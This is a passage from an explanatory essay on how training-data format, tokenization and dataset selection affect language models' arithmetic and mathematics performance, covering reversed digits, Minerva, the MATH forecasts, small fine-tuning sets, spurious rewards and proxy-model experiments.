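Each step needs only two digits and a carry, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. The model doesn't write the carry down, but it can work it out from the previous column, where 8 and 7 gave a 5.

Lee and colleagues also tried two formats that include the intermediate steps. One lists the digit sum and carry for each column, and the other describes every step in full.

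| Format | Result | Tokens per example | Tokens in the examples needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87% with 10,000 examples | 13 | Not reached |
| Reversed | 100% with 2,500 to just over 4,000 | 15 | About 40,000 to 60,000 |
| Short working | 100% with 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Full working | 100% with 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

Showing the working reduces the number of training examples needed but makes each one much longer, so reversing the answer's digits takes the least training text overall. Running the model also takes less compute, since a reversed answer takes 6 tokens and a fully worked one takes 258.

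These numbers can't be converted into a compute multiplier. Lee and colleagues usually trained for 5,000 steps, repeating the examples, so a smaller dataset did not mean less computation. The plain format also never reached 100%, so we can't tell how much more training it would have needed. The comparison also slightly favored the reversed format. The researchers had found that padding the numbers with zeros improved both formats and that a dollar sign worked as well as padding, but they added dollar signs only to the reversed format, so some of its improvement may come from them.

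A separate test supports the explanation that the reversed model uses a simpler rule. The researchers replaced the first two digits of each model's answer with random wrong ones and had it produce the third. The reversed model's third digit was never off by more than 1, as one would expect if it added the right column and sometimes got the carry wrong. The plain model's was within 1 only 62% of the time. Reversing also helped more as the numbers got longer, up to ten digits, because the plain format needed more examples while the reversed format needed roughly the same number.

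### Why addition appears suddenly

With reversed answers, the model went from being unable to add to adding perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Lee and colleagues explain this jump by comparing addition to filling in a table in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $i + j$. In matrix notation, the table is

$$M = N\mathbf{1}^{T} + \mathbf{1}N^{T}$$

where $N$ is a column containing the numbers from 1 to $n$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. A table that is the sum of two such products has rank 2, which means that it contains much less information than its size suggests. A table with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 2, just 396 numbers determine all of them.

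Each training example reveals one entry in the table. Any three rows and three columns of this table meet in nine entries, and eight of those determine the ninth, so an algorithm can fill one gap, use the new entry to fill another, and so on. If it starts with too few entries, it soon gets stuck, but with somewhat more it fills the whole table. Its success rate therefore jumps as the number of starting entries grows. On two-digit addition, both this kind of algorithm and the transformer began to succeed at about 1,500 examples.

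The comparison shows that a smooth increase in data can produce a jump, but it probably doesn't describe what the transformer does. A table-filling algorithm can't recover a row with no known entries, but when Lee and colleagues left half of all the numbers up to 999 out of training, the transformer trained on reversed answers still added those numbers perfectly. The table is also the same whichever way the answers are written, so it can't explain why the plain format does worse.

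The column rule is a better explanation. A set of 2,500 three-digit sums contains 7,500 columns, so each of the 200 cases appears about 37 times on average. That should be plenty once the model has found which digits to combine. But the model had not learned addition in general, since it could not add two-digit numbers after training on one-digit and three-digit ones.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) also complicates this explanation. It trained small transformers to add four numbers and found that they learned the higher digits of the answer before the lower ones, with or without reversal. Reversing may still make the task easier, but models apparently don't master the columns in the order a person would work through them.

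### Reversing digits in a model that can already read

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI that had already seen a great deal of ordinary arithmetic. They used 1,000 examples for each format, with spaces between the digits in the plain and reversed answers to keep each digit in its own token. These are the results for Davinci, the strongest of the three versions they tested:

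| Task | Before fine-tuning | Plain | Reversed | Short working | Full working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2% | 34% | 81% | 89% | 99.5% |
| Subtraction | 0.1% | 85% | 66% | 15% | 99.5% |

Reversing the digits more than doubled accuracy on addition but made subtraction worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had to unlearn the normal order, which is plausible but would apply to addition too. Another possible reason is that, even with reversed digits, subtraction can't be done column by column when the result can be negative. For example, 128 − 367 is −239, so the ones digit is 9, whereas 8 − 7 gives 1. To write the 9 first, the model has to work out which number is larger, which means looking at the leading digits. In another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, when the format began by comparing the numbers, most of the errors were in that comparison.

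### Grouping digits from the left or the right

Large models usually process numbers several digits at a time. The tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. It splits long numbers into groups of three from the left, whereas people place commas by counting from the right.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested whether this matters. They couldn't change the tokenizer, but writing a number with commas forces it to split the digits from the right:

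| | Split from the left | Split from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Sum | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

In the right-hand column, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry. In the left-hand column, the groups don't line up, because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added.

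On 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, so familiarity with commas isn't the main reason for the gain. Placing separators from the left instead of the right, or adding spaces around the plus sign, did not help, so the extra tokens don't explain it either.

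The errors also suggest that the problem is token alignment. On a larger set of sums, GPT-3.5 with the usual left-hand split was right about 94% of the time when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, but only 8% of the time when it had more digits than either. In nearly all of these failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth, which begins the second token, wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

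Singh and Strouse tested existing models, so this large effect of a trivial change isn't a gain from training. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well without commas in the question if it first rewrote the problem with them, so it could add well enough once the digits were in a convenient form. Singh and Strouse note that the decisive experiment would be to train the same model on the same data with different tokenizers. Even that comparison would be hard to make fair, because three-digit tokens fit more numbers into the same number of tokens.

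Smaller controlled experiments suggest that how numbers are split into tokens matters in training too. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models were consistently better at arithmetic with single-digit tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. The model's internal representation of a number encoded its last digit and whether it was even when the tokenizer used groups of three digits, but encoded neither when the tokenizer made most six-digit numbers a single token.

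The effect persisted in models from 2025. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate at long additions when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. At those lengths, splitting the digits into threes gives the same groups from the left as from the right. At other lengths, the position of the ones digit within its token depends on the length of the whole number, as *IGC* (2025) explains for Llama 3.1.

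Adding commas to numbers no longer reliably helps. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did as well or better with commas than without, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers. Gemini 2.5 appears to process numbers one digit at a time, so there are no misaligned groups for commas to correct, though this doesn't fully explain the drop.

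Tokenization now makes little difference on simple addition and subtraction. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% accuracy on these tasks for four open models, three with multi-digit tokens and one with single-digit tokens. But a survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), describes accuracy falling quickly as numbers get longer, especially in multiplication, and lists reversing the digits among the proposed remedies.

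Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. Qwen models use single digits, while OpenAI's open models and recent Llama models use groups of up to three. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) also lists OLMo 2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 as using multi-digit tokens, and Mistral as using single digits.

### Keeping the formulas in web pages

Preparing web pages for training normally includes removing the code that controls their layout. Many pages store their formulas inside that code, so removing it can leave a model to train on "the area of the circle is" instead of "the area of the circle is πr²".

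Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, avoided this when they built Minerva at Google. They collected web pages containing mathematical markup and extracted the formulas in LaTeX, the code most mathematicians write in, or in a similar plain-text notation. About 80% of the pages had formulas in one of these forms, and they discarded the formulas in the rest. This gave 17.5 billion tokens, to which they added 21 billion from scientific papers in LaTeX. They then continued training three sizes of PaLM, the company's general language model, on a mix of 95% this material and 5% ordinary text.

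The main test was MATH, whose competition problems are themselves written in LaTeX. For the last column below, each model wrote 256 solutions to each problem (64 for the largest model) and gave its most common final answer.

| Parameters | Further training | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion tokens | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion tokens | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
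| 540 billion | 26 billion tokens | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM, which has 63 times as many parameters. This fits the very high multiplier that Davidson and colleagues estimated for such text on mathematics. The advantage was much smaller on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, where the smallest Minerva scored 35.6% and a PaLM model seven times its size scored 39.1%.

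### What caused Minerva's gain

Lewkowycz and colleagues isolate the effect of voting, since the last two columns of the table come from the same models. Voting added 11 to 17 points, but it required the largest model to write 64 solutions instead of one. The gain therefore came from using more computation on each answer, not from better data.

The rest of the improvement comes from a combination of changes. Minerva had more training than PaLM, and its training text contained much more mathematics and kept formulas that ordinary cleaning would have removed. Measuring the effect of the formulas would require training another copy of PaLM on the same pages with the formulas stripped out, and the main comparisons don't include such a run.

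Prompting probably doesn't explain the difference between PaLM and Minerva, because the MATH evaluation used a fixed prompt with four worked solutions. Prompting may explain part of the improvement over the previous published record of 6.9%, which came from GPT-2, a much older model fine-tuned for the task. Checking answers with software that recognises equivalent expressions, such as $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$, added only about one point.

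Another experiment tested whether PaLM scored low mainly because it had too little training on questions in this style. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH's own training problems raised its score from 1.5% to at most 5.6%, far below Minerva's 14.1%. The same fine-tuning did not help Minerva. So familiarity with the format accounts for some of the gain, but most of it required the larger collection of technical text.

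Results on GSM8K, whose grade-school word problems use everyday language and few formulas, indirectly support the idea that notation mattered. At 540 billion parameters, the extra training raised the GSM8K score only from 56.5% to 58.8%, while the MATH score nearly quadrupled. However, MATH is also much harder, so the same pattern could come from seeing more advanced mathematics. The 62-billion-parameter model improved a lot on both tests, rising from 33.0% to 52.4% on GSM8K.

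Memorised answers probably don't explain the results. The researchers took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved most confidently, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data and found none. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, accuracy did not clearly fall.

### The forecast for MATH

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, started a contest to predict progress on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes of $5,000 per question. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022 and just over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high.

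Google announced Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that this result lay in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distribution. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57% when the best score was 68%. Progress was somewhat slower than predicted on a robustness test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

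Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may have made their ranges too narrow. But he had also paid another group, Samotsvety, to forecast MATH in 2026 with no such limit, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile even for that later date. He concluded that progress really had been surprising, and that the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have done even worse. In his follow-up, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, he says he then registered his own predictions for the next round.

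In Lewkowycz and colleagues' paper, PaLM scored 8.8% with 540 billion parameters and no special mathematical training, so a larger general model alone would not have beaten the forecast. The technical training added 24.8 points, bringing the score to more than twice the forecast, and voting added another 16.7. Steinhardt pointed out in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* that the largest Minerva scored only about 7 points higher than the 62-billion-parameter version, so further progress from size alone looked expensive.

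The timing made the result look more surprising than it was. One day earlier, the best published score was 6.9%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. Nobody had yet published a full result for davinci-002, a publicly available general-purpose OpenAI model, but it could already beat the forecast. It scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it.

A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasters should have allowed for a wider range of outcomes, because researchers had tried so few models on MATH. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This is a good argument for expecting large jumps on new benchmarks, though the commenter admitted making it in hindsight.

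*Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 42.5% on MATH with a single answer per problem, compared with Minerva's 33.6%. Today MATH is too easy to distinguish the leading models. "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", a May 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, advises designers of new tests to give up at least one of four properties that MATH had in 2021: using only text, taking little time, being easy to grade and covering tasks at which human experts are still better.

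## Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples

Google trained each version of Minerva on at least 26 billion extra tokens to raise its mathematics scores. In early 2025, two research groups reported gains of similar size from fine-tuning an open model on about a thousand worked solutions, totalling 4.7 million tokens in one case. The usual explanation is elicitation: the model had already learned the skill in pretraining, and the examples mainly taught it when to use that skill. This seems largely right, but the models that wrote the solutions also contributed to the gains, and the most striking evidence for elicitation relies on test questions that the fine-tuned model had probably memorised.

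### Two earlier cases

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, described phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs. They pretrained it on about 7 billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5 and code that a classifier had picked for its educational value. After pretraining, it solved 29% of HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model completes a function from a description. Fine-tuning on exercises of the same form raised this to 50.6%. The fine-tuning took seven hours, compared with almost four days for pretraining on the same hardware. It used about 880,000 exercises, or 180 million tokens, which is small only compared with the pretraining data.

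To check whether the exercises contained the test answers, the researchers removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, up to 40% of the set, and retrained the model. It still scored 45.1%, so most of the gain remained. But phi-1's lead over StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, came from problems with a close match in the exercises. On the 93 problems without one, phi-1 scored 26.9% and StarCoder 29.0%. On 50 new and deliberately unusual problems, fine-tuning raised phi-1's score from 37% to 52%, about the same as StarCoder's 51%.

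In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, into an assistant by fine-tuning it on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 from online forums, selecting for variety, high user ratings and a consistent style, and wrote most of the others themselves. People who compared answers to 300 prompts judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples.

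More data of the same kind did not help. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many forum answers left the quality of its responses, as graded by ChatGPT, flat. But adding 30 conversations with more than one exchange to LIMA's training set, which had none, raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45% to 76%.

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested it by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as mathematical word problems. Training on the task examples led to much better results on those tasks. A thousand examples may be enough, but apparently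 they have to demonstrate the skill as well as a helpful style.

### A thousand worked solutions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then reduced these to 1,000:

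1. They removed questions with technical or formatting faults.
2. They removed those that either of two Qwen models could already answer.
3. They repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long reasoning.

The table shows scores on AIME 2024, on 500 problems from MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
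|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| 1,000 selected, with longer thinking | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

On AIME, which has only 30 questions, training on the selected examples led the model to answer seven more questions correctly than the original model, while training on random examples led to three more. On MATH-500, random examples produced nearly three quarters of the improvement that the selected examples did. Training on the full pool took 394 GPU hours instead of 7 and led to one more correct AIME answer than training on the selected examples. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so this result doesn't establish whether the other 58,000 examples were useful.

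The selected set may also outperform random examples because it resembles the tests. Before choosing by subject, Muennighoff and colleagues picked 384 examples from three sources they considered high in quality: past AIME questions, GPQA questions, and MATH problems with long solutions. None of these examples overlapped with the test questions, but the tests came from the same three sources. AIME and GPQA together supply only about 2% of the questions in the full pool.

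The last row adds a change that requires no training. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program replaces the end marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues, often by checking its work. This gained two AIME questions and made no difference on MATH-500. In the comparison that Dohmatob and colleagues cited, the change was applied only to the model trained on the small set, which is why that model scored higher than the one trained on the full pool.

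The effect of the data overlaps with that of longer thinking, though, because the examples average 4,700 tokens each and so also teach the model to write at length before it answers. But extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Muennighoff and colleagues had the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it did worse than the fine-tuned model.

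Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions. They kept problems that even strong reasoning models often got wrong, and chose solutions that explained the difficult steps and included frequent checks of the results. Some solutions came from people and others from models, including the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
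|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5 | 59.2 |

The gain on AIME is 41 points, compared with 23 for s1 before it was made to think longer, but much of the difference comes from the starting score. The same model started at 16.5% in Ye and colleagues' tests and 26.7% in the s1 tests. Ye and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 sampled answers to each AIME question, while Muennighoff and colleagues scored one answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step.

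Ye and colleagues attribute LIMO's lead to careful selection, but they did not compare LIMO with 817 random problems from their own pool. The larger datasets also contain different kinds of solutions, and fine-tuning on NuminaMath made the model worse. A more controlled test used the same 500 problems throughout and varied only the quality of the solutions. Training on the best solutions produced AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the worst, which mostly listed steps without explaining or checking them.

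### Whether more examples still help

Muennighoff and colleagues collected results for other 32-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on reasoning examples. They also made a second version of their model s1, called s1.1, trained on new solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the same 1,000 questions. The scores for s1 and s1.1 here were measured without the "Wait" technique.

| Model | Examples | Who wrote the solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
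|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | People and several models | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model | 43.3 | not given |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | not given |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.3 or 72.6 | 49.6 |

The source of the solutions seems to matter more than their number. Switching from Gemini's solutions to DeepSeek-R1's raised the AIME 2025 score by seven questions, the same gain that the original 1,000 examples produced on AIME 2024. The two models trained on 17,000 examples differ by 20 points.

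It is harder to tell how much the 800,000 examples added. The s1 paper gives two AIME 2024 scores for the model trained on them, in different tables. The higher score is 16 points above that of s1.1, and the lower is less than 2 points above it. On AIME 2025 the two models are level, but a score near 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of about nine points. Dohmatob and colleagues cite a large gain on the hardest AIME questions, which is the best sign that larger datasets still help, though the datasets compared also differed in source.

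Selecting examples can also work in reinforcement learning, where the model practises on problems and a program rewards its answers. *LIMR* (2025) found that training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

### What elicitation predicts

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining on trillions of tokens had already exposed the model to a lot of reasoning, and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim that reasoning is latent in the pretrained model. The quality of the s1 training set fits this view, since another model graded only 53.6% of its solutions as correct. So many wrong answers would teach mathematics poorly, but they can still show how to work through a problem. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) is more doubtful, and argues that reasoning may be less superficial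 than the style changes LIMA was about.

If the elicitation reading is right, the same examples should help some base models far more than others, and the base model's own ability should limit the result. This limit can be well above its ordinary score. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

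If a model solves a math problem in 5% of its attempts, fine-tuning could make the successful approach its usual one and raise accuracy to nearly 100% without teaching it any new mathematics. Elicitation, which draws out abilities a model already has, can't help if the model would never find the answer. Researchers therefore often use the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts as a rough ceiling on what elicitation can achieve.

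Ye and colleagues tested the first prediction by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This model has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5-32B, but its pretraining data was weaker, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5. This is good evidence that the base model matters, but these scores don't show how much Qwen1.5 gained from fine-tuning.

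### Rewards from a coin toss

A more extreme test removes the useful information from the training signal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers, the usual method, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

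Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to produce the better answers. The difference between model families also fits the prediction that the gain depends on the base model. It is less obvious why random rewards have any consistent effect, since they raise the probability of a given answer as often as they lower it.

*Spurious Rewards* explains this as a side effect of clipping, a safeguard in the training method. Once a token's probability has moved a certain proportion, say 20%, from its earlier value, clipping blocks updates that would push it further away but allows those that would push it back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token with a probability of 50% has limits at 40% and 60%, and random pushes keep it between them. A token at 85% has limits at 68% and 102%.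 Since no probability can exceed 100%, this token can fall below the lower limit and be pushed back up, but it can never pass the upper one and be pushed back down. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely, which strengthens whatever the model usually does. For Qwen2.5-Math, Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning in Python code that it doesn't run.

### Memorised test questions

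Wu and colleagues argue that the model was mostly recalling answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each test problem and asked it to continue. A model that had never seen the problems should rarely reproduce the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

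Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each question. The pattern across dates strongly suggests that its pretraining data contained many of the older problems, often with solutions.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards had at most a small and unstable effect on the 5-step problems and no reliable effect on the 10-step ones. They say this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation for the earlier gains. That conclusion seems too strong, because a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long arithmetic.

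A simpler explanation for part of the original gain may be that the model learned to handle the standard chat format. Qwen's base models had not learned to use this format, and they do much worse when their input is wrapped in it. Without the wrapper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score before training was about as high as the score it reached through reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated how well their models did before training. Training that teaches a model to handle a format still elicits a skill, but a much less interesting one than reasoning.

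Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, and the abstract of the conference version still attributes the gain to clipping and to habits from pretraining. Later retests support parts of each account:

- *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other uninformative rewards could also help a Llama model, but on only two kinds of task. Memorised mathematics problems in Qwen can't explain that.
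- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and doesn't give it useful information about which answers are right.
- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came with them, in Llama and OLMo 2 as well as Qwen. The instruction may have been enough to bring out useful behaviour for the random updates to reinforce.

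*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, treats the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also reports that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's past training can determine how it responds to new training, but it gives little support to the idea that random rewards can bring out general mathematical ability.

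Contamination also affects s1 and LIMO, since their headline scores are on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. The memorisation results above come from a smaller, specialised Qwen model, but the 32-billion-parameter model probably shares much of its pretraining data. s1's score fell from 50.0% on AIME 2024 to 26.7% on AIME 2025, as expected if it had memorised some of the older questions. But s1.1 scored 50.0% on the 2025 exam, which took place after the release of Qwen2.5, so memorisation can't be the main source of its ability.

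### How much credit the small dataset deserves

In the LIMO results, the large gain on AIME 2024 required both stronger pretraining and fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Qwen2.5 scored 16.5% without the fine-tuning examples, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% with them, and Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% with them. A developer who already has Qwen2.5 can get a large gain from little extra compute, about seven GPU hours in the case of s1. But that gain can't be treated as a compute multiplier on the whole of training, because the fine-tuning figure leaves out the compute used for the base model and for the model that wrote the solutions.

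The choice of examples explains less of the improvement than the titles of these papers suggest. In s1, training on carefully selected examples led to four more correct AIME answers than training on randomly selected ones, and some of that difference may come from including past AIME questions. Having a stronger model write the solutions produced a larger gain on AIME 2025.

Further training can apparently build on a latent skill as well as elicit it. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, Qwen did better after training with correct rewards than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Nobody has shown this for fine-tuning on a thousand worked solutions. The latent skill itself has to come from earlier training, and Wu and colleagues cite work in which mid-training on mathematical text made Llama models better both before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics and code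 that Qwen's developers put into pretraining therefore probably affected s1 and LIMO more than the fine-tuning examples did.

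## Forecasting a gain from small experiments

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples takes a few GPU hours, so a developer can try it directly. Pretraining takes too much compute to repeat with every promising dataset. But unlike the professional forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH, a developer can run experiments before making a prediction. Developers usually train a small proxy model on each candidate dataset, then use the dataset that produced the best one for the full run.

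The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers compared classifiers for sorting web pages by quality. They did this mainly by training models on the pages each classifier chose, because agreement with human judgments did not necessarily predict how efficiently a model would learn from those pages.

Small experiments are fairly good at showing which of two datasets is better. They are much worse at predicting how large the advantage will be in a full run, and they can miss an advantage that appears only in larger models.

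### Ranking 25 datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested the method by also training the larger models that a developer would normally have to do without. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds. The datasets included C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and variants with different filters and mixtures. They then compared pairs of datasets and measured how often the ranking from small models matched the ranking at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten sets of multiple-choice questions.

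Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets was better for training a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so each small model used about 2% of the compute of a large one. Testing all 25 datasets with small models therefore takes a little more than half the compute of training one large model.

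Reliability varied greatly between benchmarks. On the easier part of ARC, models using 100,000 times less compute than the full run gave useful rankings. HellaSwag needed far more compute, and its rankings started to improve only once the small models used more than a certain amount. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that did better than guessing were partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models.

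Some of these failures came from scoring answers as right or wrong. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that small models gave to the correct answer, they could predict more than 80% of the comparisons on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with 0.01% of the full compute. The same change worked for two sets of programming problems that the small models almost never solved. On two sets of mathematics problems, however, the rankings stayed close to chance.

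A developer can also train several sizes on each dataset and extrapolate. The standard version first fits the loss $L$ as a function of compute $C$, then the accuracy as a function of the loss:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

All the other letters are constants fitted to the small models. In principle, the fitted curves can show that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, which a ranking at a single size can't do. But none of the eight versions of this method that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than a single-size ranking with the same compute. Training at each extra size uses compute that could have gone into a larger proxy, and fitting the curves adds error.

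### When the difference is smaller than the noise

Even a perfect extrapolation method would start from noisy scores. Suppose dataset A is truly 1 point better than dataset B, but the random seed makes the scores of individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ points, and B beats A in 24% of comparisons. The table shows how often the worse dataset would win.

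| True difference | One run on each dataset | Three runs on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% | 27% |
| 1 point | 24% | 11% |
| 2 points | 8% | 1% |

For some datasets, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations as high as 2 points on most tasks, even at 1 billion parameters. With that much noise, a true difference of 2 points is as hard to detect as a difference of 1 point in the table. Halving the noise takes four times as many runs.

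Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same models to study what makes a benchmark reliable. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between datasets by the noise within a training run. This ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often experiments with small models identified the better dataset, while the spread or the noise alone explained little.

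One training run gives a reasonable estimate of the noise in a benchmark score. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter run, the score on the harder part of ARC moved within a range of 1.7 points. This kind of variation closely tracked the variation between seeds, so estimating either doesn't require extra runs. Heineman and colleagues also made predictions more reliable by averaging the scores of several late checkpoints.

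### Rankings that change with the learning rate

More seeds don't help if the training settings favour one dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a 125-million-parameter model to compare DCLM with a version that had more of the repetitive text removed. DCLM was better at one common learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

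Datasets should be compared by how well each can do with its own best training settings, because the team that trains the full model will tune the settings to whichever dataset it receives. Researchers usually keep the settings fixed to make the comparison fair. Wang and colleagues criticise *DataDecide* for training its large models with the same settings on every dataset.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the change in validation loss is approximately

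$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h$$

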